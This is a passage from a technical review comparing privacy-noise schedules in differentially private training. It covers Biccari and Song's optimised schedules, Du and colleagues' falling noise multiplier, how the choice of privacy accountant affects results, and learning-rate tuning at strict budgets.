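averaged over the simulated runs. One forward and one backward pass give this number for every step at once. The alternative would be to nudge each ρ_t in turn and rerun the simulation for each nudge.

The third stage multiplies each charge by e^(−αh_t), where α sets the size of the change, and then rescales all the charges by a common factor so that they again sum to the budget. A floor of 10⁻⁵ stops any charge from reaching zero, which would require infinite noise.

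A two-step run shows how quickly this can work. Suppose the final error is 1/ρ₁ + 4/ρ₂ and the budget is 1. With equal charges of 0.5, the error is 10 and the derivatives are −4 and −16. With α = 0.05, the update multiplies the charges by 1.22 and 2.23, and rescaling gives 0.354 and 0.646, which lowers the error to 9.02. The best division, one third and two thirds, has an error of 9.

A fair comparison requires every schedule to use exactly the same total budget. Biccari and Song also tried a standard optimiser that only penalises schedules for exceeding the budget. All 540 schedules it produced on three of the tasks exceeded it, by a median of 63%, and had to be rescaled. After rescaling, their average tracking errors were within about 0.1% of the main algorithm's. A third optimiser, projected gradient descent, came within 0.02%. The gains below therefore do not depend on which algorithm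 found the schedules. The main algorithm was faster, however, taking 18% to 36% less time than projected gradient descent to reach the same precision.

### Four tasks and five simpler rules

The tasks are small enough to simulate hundreds of times:

| Task | Model | Parameters | Steps | Batch | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | Logistic regression on generated data | 64 | 60 | 256 | 0.18 |
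| Fashion-constant | Network with one hidden layer, random start | 6,634 | 45 | 192 | 0.15 |
| Fashion-restart | Same network, pretrained on public images | 6,634 | 45 | 192 | 0.02, then 0.075 from step 26 |
| Nonlinear head | Small classifier on top of a frozen, publicly trained layer | 86 | 120 | 384 | 1 |

The last three use Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, with 8,000 private training images. Biccari and Song ran every combination of task and budget with ten seeds, and for each seed all the schedules used the same data, starting parameters and batches. The budgets were ρ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, but the nonlinear head used only the first two. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard conversion gives ε of about 3.6, 5.3 and 7.8.

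A gain over uniform noise could come from a much simpler idea than simulating the whole run. Biccari and Song therefore included five rules that need less information:

| Rule | Charge of step t is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Uniform | A constant |
| Learning-rate | η_t |
| Decay | η_t, reduced by the shrinkage that the later weight penalties cause |
| Geometric | η_t e^(kt/(T−1)), with k tuned on the public data |
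| Linearised | The square-root law, with curvature taken along the noise-free run |

The learning-rate rule needs no data at all. With a constant learning rate it is the same as the uniform schedule.

### A jump in the learning rate explains the largest gain

On the tabular task, the optimised schedule gave later steps more budget, with the last third of the steps receiving 1.26 to 1.36 times as much charge as the first third. Its tracking error was 1.0% to 1.8% below that of uniform noise. Under the square-root law, the reduction relative to uniform noise is v/(1 + v), where v is the variance of the charges divided by the square of their mean. If the charges rise in a straight line by the reported amounts, v is between 1.0% and 1.7%, close to the measured reductions. The reduction grows with the square of the difference in charge between early and late steps, so only a strongly unequal schedule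 would lower the error much.

On Fashion-constant the optimised schedule was almost uniform, and its tracking error differed from that of uniform noise by less than 0.02%. Noise from the first step moved the final model about as far as noise from the last, whereas Hong and colleagues measured exponential growth in influence in a similar type of network on MNIST. Their runs were longer and used all the data at every step, but the choice of target may explain more of the difference. Tracking error also counts noise in directions that do not affect the loss, and updates do little to remove that noise. The test therefore does not show whether a schedule designed for the loss would have beaten uniform noise on this task.

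The gain was far larger in Fashion-restart, where the learning rate jumps from 0.02 to 0.075 after 25 steps, so a unit of noise then moves the model 3.75 times as far. Relative to uniform noise, the optimised schedule cut tracking error by 27.45% and the learning-rate rule cut it by 27.47%.

The factor from Wu and colleagues' bound, T Σ η_t²/(Σ η_t)², reproduces the figure. It applies here if later updates neither shrink nor amplify earlier noise. With T = 45, Σ η_t = 2 and Σ η_t² = 0.1225, the learning-rate rule's error divided by the uniform schedule's is

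4 / (45 × 0.1225) = 0.726

which is a reduction of 27.4%. With ρ = 0.5 the two schedules are:

| Steps | Learning rate | σ, uniform | σ, learning-rate rule | Share of budget, uniform | Share of budget, learning-rate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 0.02 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 56% | 25% |
| 26–45 | 0.075 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 44% | 75% |

So on this task the simulation produced a rule that a designer could have derived from the learning rates alone. When Biccari and Song replaced the labels of 800 of the 8,000 public design images with wrong ones, added noise to the features and recomputed the schedule, the reduction was still 27.45%. The schedule depends almost entirely on the learning rates, so corrupting the images could hardly change it. The check is therefore weak evidence that schedules designed on public data transfer in general.

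The optimised schedule also improved test accuracy. At ρ = 0.25, the average rose from 68.61% with uniform noise to 69.43% with the optimised schedule. At each budget, the optimised schedule closed about a third of the accuracy gap between uniform noise and noise-free training, which implies a noise-free accuracy of roughly 71%. Each accuracy is an average over 256 noisy runs for each of the ten seeds, and the improvements at all three budgets remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The learning-rate rule again did almost exactly as well.

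This is the cleanest evidence in the literature covered so far that unequal noise alone can improve a model's accuracy. However, the run did not use the usual falling learning rate, under which the same rule favours the early steps.

Before private training, the network trained for 300 noise-free steps on 12,000 public images from the same collection. Without this pretraining it would have learned little, because at ρ = 0.5 the noise vector under the uniform schedule has a length of about 10, while a clipped gradient has a length of at most 1.75.

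### Where simulating the noise did better

On the nonlinear head the learning rate is constant and the weight penalty is tiny, so the learning-rate and decay rules are uniform or nearly so. Any gain has to come from how the updates carry noise forward. The table gives the average reduction in tracking error from using the optimised schedule instead of each rule, with 95% confidence intervals and the number of seeds on which it won:

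| Compared with | ρ = 0.5 | Wins | ρ = 0.25 | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (same as learning-rate) | 7.7% (6.0 to 9.4) | 10 of 10 | 4.3% (3.6 to 5.1) | 10 of 10 |
| Decay | 7.9% (6.2 to 9.6) | 10 of 10 | 4.4% (3.6 to 5.2) | 10 of 10 |
| Geometric, tuned | 3.3% (2.6 to 4.0) | 10 of 10 | 2.2% (1.8 to 2.6) | 10 of 10 |
| Linearised | 5.1% (−2.1 to 12.2) | 8 of 10 | 2.8% (0.4 to 5.2) | 7 of 10 |

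The advantage over the geometric rule is small but consistent. Combining the rows suggests that the geometric curve, which has one tuned number, captured a little over half of the available gain at ρ = 0.5 and about half at ρ = 0.25. For a designer who cannot simulate the whole run, using it would increase tracking error by only two or three per cent.

The optimised schedule's average advantage over the linearised rule is larger than its advantage over the geometric rule, but neither comparison with the linearised rule was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, even though the uncorrected interval at ρ = 0.25 excludes zero. The linearised rule's results varied widely between seeds. At ρ = 0.5, it beat the optimised schedule on two of the ten seeds, but on another the optimised schedule's error was 32.4% lower. Without that seed, the average advantage at ρ = 0.5 drops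 from 5.1% to about 2%.

At each budget, Biccari and Song examined the seed for which the optimised schedule had the largest advantage over the linearised one. In both cases, the two schedules spent more of the budget early, the opposite of the falling-noise schedules that most experimenters have tried. The optimised schedule was less extreme, giving less to the very first steps and more to later ones.

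For one of these cases, Biccari and Song also tested the linearised formula against a full simulation with fresh noise on the same public records. The formula predicted that the optimised schedule's error would be 43.5% higher than the linearised schedule's, but in the simulation it was 31.7% lower. The formula takes its curvature from the noise-free run, and a noisy run visits other points, where the curvature differs. Updates that amplify noise would explain both the wrong prediction and the early spending of the privacy budget. A network with random starting weights and a learning rate of 1 could well amplify noise, although Biccari and Song do not trace the cause.

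Two hand-picked cases cannot establish that spending more of the privacy budget early suits small classifiers in general, but they do show that lowering the noise over time by default can shift the budget in the wrong direction. There is also no evidence that the gain improves predictions, because Biccari and Song compared accuracy only on the two tasks that train the full network. An 8% reduction in squared distance might not noticeably change accuracy.

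### Random batches would shrink the gain

All of these comparisons treat the batches as public. This is fair within the experiment, but it puts the runs in a different noise regime from ordinary private training, which keeps the batches secret.

The difference is large for Fashion-restart. Each batch holds 2.4% of the private images, and the 45 steps together make about one pass through them. At ρ = 0.5 the additive rule requires a uniform multiplier of 6.7. With secret random batches, the central-limit formula reaches a matching guarantee with a multiplier of about 0.52, well inside the region where quiet steps become expensive. Repeating the arithmetic for the learning-rate jump under that formula gives:

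| Accounting | σ, uniform | Variance before the jump ÷ after, best schedule | Gain of best schedule | Gain of learning-rate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public batches | 6.7 | 3.75 | 27% | 27% |
| Secret random batches | 0.52 | 1.6 | About 10% | None (about 1% worse than uniform) |

The formula is only a rough guide at noise this low, and the calculation still assumes that updates leave old noise unchanged, but the direction of the result is clear. The learning-rate rule is a good default at high noise but should not be carried over to runs with noise multipliers below 1, where the designer has to recompute the schedule with the accountant the run will use. Biccari and Song's algorithm would need a new budget constraint because it relies on privacy losses adding up across steps.

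### The optimiser is part of the comparison

Biccari and Song simulated gradient descent without momentum, but most networks are trained with it. Controlled tests of a related question, how to correlate the noise between steps, suggest that leaving out momentum could change which design performs best. Gupta and Viswanadha (2026), in *MOMENT-DP*, compared nine noise designs at the same privacy guarantee, ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. One design, NoiseCurve, fits the correlations to the curvature of the loss but assumes no momentum.

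One comparison of nine designs used a private logistic regression with 16 parameters, trained on 4,096 records with the same 30 seeds for each design. Without momentum, NoiseCurve came second, with an excess loss of 0.00505 against 0.00497 for the best. With a momentum of 0.9 and everything else unchanged, it came last, at 0.106 against 0.084. It also came last under two schedules that lower the learning rate during training.

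The designs divide the noise differently from an unequal schedule, but with momentum, both kinds of noise pass through the same running average of gradients. A schedule optimised for plain gradient descent could therefore lose its advantage, or do harm, when training uses momentum. When Gupta and Viswanadha included momentum in the formula that predicts the damage, the formula ranked pairs of designs correctly 95.1% of the time in the wider logistic-regression study, compared with 91.8% for the best formula without momentum.

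They could not confirm any reversal on a neural network. In a CIFAR-10 test with five seeds and 100 steps, the best and worst designs differed by only 0.29 to 0.48 points of accuracy. Since such different designs performed so similarly, a test of that size is unlikely to detect the effect of a moderately unequal schedule.

### A null result with exact accounting

Che, Xu and Wu (*StraightDP*, 2026) tested a planned allocation under the conditions that Biccari and Song left out: random batches, a numerical accountant, 2,000 steps and a transformer model. The model is a rectified flow, which learns to turn random noise into an image by moving along straight lines. Che and colleagues first trained it on public images of Japanese characters and then privately on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

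The "time" in their time-varying plan is a position along the path from noise to image, not in the training run. They split the private steps into four groups, each of which trains the model on one stretch of the path, and give each group its own clipping norm and noise multiplier. A planner uses public information to produce five candidate plans, one uniform and the others increasingly unequal. It scales each plan's noise so that all five have the same ε under the privacy accountant, scores the plans with a formula that uses only public data, and picks the best. Since the uniform plan is among the candidates, the chosen plan can never score lower than uniform noise, though its images could still be worse.

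Che and colleagues judged the images by training a classifier on them and testing it on real digits. The table gives that accuracy for uniform noise and then for the plan, averaged over three seeds. In two of the rows the model also learned from class averages, which the trainer measures once, with noise, for 23.5% of ε:

| Model | ε = 0.3 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 5.5% → 5.6% | 20.7% → 22.6% | 62.0% → 64.1% |
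| Pixels, with class averages | 48.4% → 44.3% | 70.6% → 72.4% | 85.9% → 84.8% |
| Compressed images | 43.4% → 40.8% | 70.9% → 69.5% | 80.8% → 79.8% |
| Compressed images, with class averages | 69.5% → 68.2% | 81.4% → 81.1% | 84.3% → 83.9% |

The plan was ahead in four of the twelve comparisons and behind in the rest. Its largest gain, 2.1 points, came from runs whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.6 points across seeds. The plan was behind in all six comparisons on compressed images, where most results varied much less. Che and colleagues conclude that the plan's contribution is within seed noise, and they recommend uniform noise.

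The clipping norm changes between groups along with the plan, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of allocation. The planner shapes the clipping norms first and then searches for a single noise scale, so the plans may have differed from uniform noise more in their clipping than in their privacy loss at each step. Three seeds were also too few to detect a gain of a few tenths of a percentage point on pixels. The experiment did detect the gain from using part of the privacy budget on the class averages, which raised the pixel model's accuracy at ε = 1 from 20.7% to 70.6%, with uniform noise in both cases.

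## Evidence on strict privacy budgets

Researchers often claim that noise schedules help most when ε is small. A strict budget requires more noise, so there seems to be more to gain from placing it well. Du and colleagues concluded from their experiments that their method's advantage grew as the privacy requirement tightened, but most of the extra gain at small ε in their results comes from lowering the clipping norm. Hong and colleagues make a similar claim in *Dynamic Privacy Budget Allocation Improves Data Efficiency of Differentially Private Gradient Descent*, but their convergence bound implies the opposite.

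### The bound predicts smaller gains

Only the constant a in the bound, the relative damage from a single step that uses the whole privacy budget ρ, depends on that budget. Since a is inversely proportional to ρ, dividing the budget by ten multiplies a by ten.

The next table uses γ = 0.9 and the best run length for each schedule. The ε values rest on the assumption that a = 10⁻⁴ at the worked example's budget (ε = 4, δ = 10⁻⁸) and that only the budget then changes.

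| a | ε | Best uniform run | Best scheduled run | Reduction | First-step variance ÷ last-step variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 14 | 0.0075 (66 steps) | 0.0038 (106 steps) | 50% | 250 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 4 | 0.053 (44 steps) | 0.037 (63 steps) | 31% | 26 |
| 10⁻³ | 1.2 | 0.296 (21 steps) | 0.275 (24 steps) | 7% | 3.4 |
| 10⁻² | 0.38 | 0.794 (4 steps) | 0.793 (4 steps) | 0.1% | 1.2 |

Varying the noise helps less under a strict privacy budget because the budget allows only a few useful steps. In a four-step run, noise in the last step does 1.4 times as much damage as noise in the first, so the best schedule is nearly uniform. In a 63-step run the ratio is almost 700, so the schedule can move most of the noise to steps where it does little damage.

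Noise also makes up a smaller part of the bound when the budget is strict. The rest of the bound is γ^T, the distance from the optimum that remains because the run stops after T steps, and the noise schedule does not affect it for a given T. Under uniform noise at the best run length, noise accounts for 82% of the bound at a = 10⁻⁴ and 17% at the stricter a = 10⁻².

For the best schedule, the minimum has a simple form. Let c = a/(1 − √γ)² and x = γ^(T/2). The bound is then

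x² + c(1 − x)²

which is smallest at x = c/(1 + c), where it also equals c/(1 + c). For γ = 0.9, c is 380a. Once a exceeds about 1/380, c is above 1 and the best possible run removes less than half of the starting excess loss. A budget that strict leaves little for any schedule to improve.

Biccari and Song's controlled comparisons are consistent with this. The gain was smaller at ρ = 0.25 than at 0.5 on the nonlinear head, and it was the same at every budget after the learning-rate jump.

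### How a schedule can seem to help more

The pattern is different when the number of steps stays fixed as the budget tightens. Over 100 steps with γ = 0.9, the best schedule lowers the bound by 62% in each of the last three rows of the table, while the absolute gap grows tenfold from row to row, from 0.06 to 0.6 to 6 times the starting excess loss. But at a = 10⁻² neither run is useful, because the bound is 10 for uniform noise and 3.8 for the schedule, compared with 1 for an untrained model.

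Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results follow the same pattern. When the methods shared a setting, matched noise had its widest lead at the strictest budget, but the lead almost disappeared at every budget once each method used its own best setting.

Hong and colleagues' approximate formula for the length of the uniform run also exaggerates the schedule's theoretical advantage. At a = 10⁻², the formula prescribes 23 steps, which gives a bound of 2.2. The schedule's bound of 0.79 is 64% lower, but a uniform run of four steps reaches the same bound.

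The same problem weakens their argument about sharply curved losses, where κ is very large. They conclude that the uniform bound then grows as 1/a while the schedule's bound stays constant. For κ = 1,000 and a = 10⁻², their formula gives the uniform run 95 steps and a bound of about 87, although taking no steps would give a bound of 1. Most of the schedule's apparent advantage comes from making the uniform run far too long.

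Their MNIST experiment varied the number of records at a single budget. This tests the budget indirectly, because halving the records has the same effect on a as cutting ρ to a quarter. The schedule's larger advantage with more records therefore agrees with the table.

The bound omits one effect that favours schedules at small ε. It uses the full-batch privacy loss of each step, but with secret random batches the privacy loss rises steeply when the noise multiplier is low. Strict budgets keep the multiplier high, so low-noise late steps add relatively less privacy loss. Du and colleagues' MNIST run at ε = 0.4 had 5,000 steps with batches of about 250 images, and by the central-limit formula it needs a constant multiplier of about 2.6. At that level, a step's privacy loss is only 8% above its full-batch value, μ_t². A run of the same length at ε = 2 needs a multiplier of about 0.86, where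 a step's privacy loss is 2.1 times its full-batch value. Part of the gain that the bound predicts at loose budgets would therefore disappear in sampled training.

### Du and colleagues' experiments

Du and colleagues tested growing-μ_t (the falling multiplier), a falling clipping norm and a combination of the two against constant noise. They used the central-limit formula for all four, with δ set to a tenth of one divided by the number of records. Their tasks ranged from digit images to film reviews and chest X-rays. On MNIST, a convolutional network reached these test accuracies, compared with 98.83% without privacy:

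| Method | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.6 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | 91.18% | 93.80% | 95.50% |
| Falling multiplier | 91.67% | 94.49% | 96.06% |
| Falling clipping norm | 93.95% | 95.17% | 96.17% |
| Both | 94.35% | 95.21% | 96.34% |

Du and colleagues emphasise that the combined method's lead over constant noise shrinks from 3.17 points at ε = 0.4 to 0.84 at ε = 1.2. Nearly all of the change comes from the clipping norm. Lowering only the clipping norm over training gained 2.77 points at ε = 0.4 and 0.67 at ε = 1.2, while lowering only the noise multiplier gained 0.49 and 0.56.

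The next table extends the comparison to all their datasets. It gives the gain from the falling multiplier alone, first in percentage points and then as a share of the accuracy gap between constant noise and training without privacy:

| Dataset | ε | Gain (points) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4, 0.6, 1.2 | 0.49, 0.69, 0.56 | 6%, 14%, 17% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.4, 1.2, 2 | 1.04, 0.50, 0.55 | 9%, 7%, 10% |
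| IMDB film reviews | 0.5, 1, 3, 6, 9 | 1.30, 0.14, 0.36, 0.41, −0.04 | 7%, 1%, 5%, 8%, −1% |
| Personal names by country | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1.39, 1.61, 1.64, 1.35 | 8%, 15%, 23%, 23% |
| Federated MNIST, 250,000 clients | 0.1, 0.4, 1 | 0.28, 0.22, 0.11 | 5%, 7%, 4% |
| Federated MNIST, 500,000 clients | 0.1, 0.4, 1 | 0.83, 0.21, 0.16 | 20%, 9%, 8% |
| Chest X-rays | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.36, 0.47, 0.57 | 8%, 12%, 16% |

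The falling noise multiplier beat constant noise in 23 of the 24 comparisons, by 0.63 points on average, so a small gain looks likely. It is less clear how the gain depends on ε. In percentage points, the gain was largest at the strictest budget on four of the seven datasets. On the chest X-rays it grew steadily as the budget loosened, and on the names dataset it hardly changed.

Varying the noise closed a larger share of the gap between private and non-private accuracy at the strictest budget than at looser ones on only one dataset, federated MNIST with 500,000 clients. This share is closer than the gain in points to what the bound measures, which is the reduction in excess loss relative to uniform noise. The gap is wider at stricter budgets, so a method that closed the same share of it at every budget would gain the most points at the strictest one.

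The pattern that Du and colleagues report is much stronger for the combined method, which lowers both the clipping norm and the noise multiplier during training. Its lead in percentage points was largest at the strictest budget on six of the seven datasets. Lowering the multiplier as well as the clipping norm raised accuracy in all 24 comparisons, by 0.33 points on average, but this extra gain did not vary consistently with ε.

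According to Du and colleagues, the falling noise multiplier slows early progress but improves later accuracy, while the lower clipping norm makes the updates more stable. In their MNIST run at ε = 0.4, the gradients grew for a while under constant noise instead of shrinking, and combining the two methods prevented this.

The comparison was not quite even. The new methods have parameters that set how far the noise multiplier or the clipping norm falls during the run. Du and colleagues tried eight values of each, which gave the combined method 64 candidates. They do not describe a similar search for the constant-noise runs or count the privacy loss from searching. Picking the best of eight equally good candidates overstates its performance by about 1.4 standard deviations on average, and picking the best of 64 by about 2.3, but Du and colleagues report no standard deviations. The combined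 method did beat constant noise over a wide range of both parameters, so luck in the search is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

The grid did not include a constant multiplier, and even its mildest setting raised μ_t by a quarter over the run. This may be why the decreasing multiplier did slightly worse than constant noise on the film reviews at ε = 9.

The privacy accounting is less certain at looser budgets, because the central-limit formula can understate the privacy loss at low noise multipliers, as Gopi and colleagues found. In the MNIST run at ε = 0.4, even the steepest schedule on Du and colleagues' grid ends with a multiplier of about 1.3. In a run of the same length at ε = 2, the steepest schedule would end at about 0.5, where the formula may understate the privacy loss of the schedule more than that of constant noise. The strict-budget comparisons are therefore more reliable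 in this respect.

### Loose accounting costs more than a poor schedule

Du and colleagues also ran two older methods that lower the noise during training but use looser accounting. One is Yu and colleagues' method, with zCDP and no credit for random sampling. The other uses truncated concentrated differential privacy, which gives some credit for it. The table compares them with constant noise under the central-limit formula:

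| Method | MNIST, ε = 0.4 | MNIST, ε = 1.2 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.4 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling noise, zCDP | 10.28% | 65.33% | 9.86% | 72.18% |
| Falling noise, truncated version | 26.93% | 92.60% | 53.69% | 77.58% |
| Constant noise, central limit | 91.18% | 95.50% | 76.77% | 82.55% |

MNIST has ten classes, so an accuracy of about 10% is no better than guessing. At ε = 0.4 on MNIST, the choice of accountant changed accuracy by about 81 points, while lowering the noise multiplier during training added half a point under the central-limit formula. Constant noise with the tighter accounting beat both older methods at every budget where Du and colleagues compared them.

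A rough calculation explains the failure. The MNIST run of 5,000 steps makes about 21 passes through the data, and under Yu and colleagues' rule for shuffled batches, each pass adds 1/(2σ²) to the zCDP privacy loss. For ε = 0.4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the zCDP budget is only ρ = 0.0034, so a constant noise multiplier would have to be about 55. The central-limit formula allows 2.6 for the same run, or 21 times less noise, and no reasonable schedule can make up for that difference.

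Looser accounting reduces accuracy less as the budget grows. On MNIST, the truncated version was 64 points less accurate than constant noise at ε = 0.4, 11 points less at ε = 0.6 and 3 points less at ε = 1.2. An experiment that uses a tight accountant for a new schedule and loose ones for older methods will therefore make the new schedule appear to help most at small ε, whatever its shape.

The noise multiplier of 2.6 assumes independent random sampling, so it does not apply to a run that shuffles the data. Such a run does need some of the extra noise.

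### The learning rate has to follow the budget

A fair test at small ε also needs a suitable learning rate. In *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings*, Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues (2026) studied how the error of private optimisers grows as ε shrinks. They modelled training as a stochastic differential equation, which treats the updates as continuous movement with random disturbances. All their runs kept the noise constant across steps.

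They compared DP-SGD with DP-SignSGD, which clips the gradients and adds noise in the same way but then keeps only the sign of each coordinate, so every parameter moves up or down by exactly the learning rate η. DP-SignSGD is a simplified substitute for DP-Adam, the private version of Adam, an optimiser that is called adaptive because it rescales each coordinate by its recent size.

The difference between the two is visible in a model with one parameter x, loss ½hx² and absolute noise s much larger than the gradient hx. The sign of a very noisy gradient is right only slightly more often than it is wrong, so the average movement is about 0.8ηhx/s. For small learning rates:

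| | DP-SGD | DP-SignSGD |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement towards the optimum | ηhx | 0.8ηhx/s |
| Variance added by each step | η²s² | η² |
| Loss at which training settles | ηs²/4 | 0.31ηs |

For a given run length and δ, the noise s is roughly proportional to 1/ε. With fixed settings, halving ε therefore quadruples the final loss of DP-SGD but only doubles that of DP-SignSGD. Halving ε does not change the speed of DP-SGD, but it makes DP-SignSGD take about twice as long to settle. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues proved the corresponding results for smooth losses under the PL condition, with clipping and noise from random batch selection.

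At fixed settings, the better method also depends on the batch noise. In the analysis, DP-SignSGD always reaches the lower error when this noise is large. When it is small, DP-SignSGD does better below a threshold value of ε, and DP-SGD does better above it. In logistic regression on IMDB reviews, the threshold fell from ε ≈ 1.12 with batches of 48 to about 0.79 with batches of 80. The experiments also included training on Stack Overflow posts. On both datasets, the final loss followed the predicted 1/ε² and 1/ε curves, DP-Adam behaved like DP-SignSGD, and DP-SGD diverged at the smallest ε values.

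Retuning for each privacy budget removes most of the difference between DP-SGD and the adaptive methods. When the budget is strict, the best learning rate for DP-SGD is proportional to ε, and at that rate its error also grows as 1/ε. The best learning rate for DP-SignSGD does not depend on ε. When Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues tuned the learning rate and clipping norm for each budget, the three optimisers reached similar losses. DP-SGD had first seemed to fail at small ε because the grid did not contain a low enough learning rate, and a wider grid brought it level with the adaptive methods. The same kind of mistake affects comparisons of noise schedules.

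The result suggests that a learning rate chosen at a loose budget makes constant-noise DP-SGD perform worse than it could at a strict one. Any method that reduces late noise would then appear to help more as ε falls. Du and colleagues list a single learning rate for MNIST, 0.15, although the linear rule would cut it to a third of its value as ε falls from 1.2 to 0.4.

Lowering the clipping norm can partly substitute for retuning the learning rate. When most gradients exceed the clipping norm C, both the clipped gradient and its noise are proportional to C, so reducing C has almost the same effect as reducing the learning rate. This may explain why the falling clipping norm gained so much on MNIST at ε = 0.4, but it cannot explain the gains on the film reviews. There, Du and colleagues trained with DP-Adam, whose best learning rate barely depends on ε, and the combined method still gained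 2.0 points at ε = 0.5 and about 1 point at each looser budget.

A lower learning rate also reduces the gain from varying the noise, because each update then removes less of the earlier noise. In the PL bound with κ = 10, cutting the learning rate from 1/M to a third of that raises γ from 0.9 to 0.944. Over 100 steps, the best schedule's noise term is then 62% of the uniform schedule's, compared with 38% at a learning rate of 1/M. The theory recommends lowering the learning rate at strict budgets, so the gain from unequal noise should be smaller there.

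In the one-parameter model with sign-based updates, each step adds the same variance η² however noisy the gradient was, and the noise matters only because it slows progress. The progress made by step t is proportional to 1/s_t, which with full batches and a constant clipping norm is proportional to √ρ_t. For a fixed total budget, the sum of √ρ_t is largest when every step has an equal share. Uniform noise therefore covers the starting distance fastest, which is the main problem when the budget is strict. Lower late noise helps only once the run has had time to settle, because it then strengthens the pull towards the optimum in the final steps. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues did not test unequal noise, and Du and colleagues' film-review experiment is inconclusive, since the falling multiplier gained 1.30 points at ε = 0.5 and only 0.14 at ε = 1.

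Because tuning on the private data uses up privacy budget, Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues recommend an adaptive optimiser when the trainer cannot retune for each ε. If the trainer keeps DP-SGD, a learning rate found at one strict budget can be scaled in proportion to ε without spending more privacy budget on tuning. Researchers comparing noise schedules should scale the constant-noise run's learning rate in the same way before attributing its poor accuracy at small ε to the uniform division of the budget.
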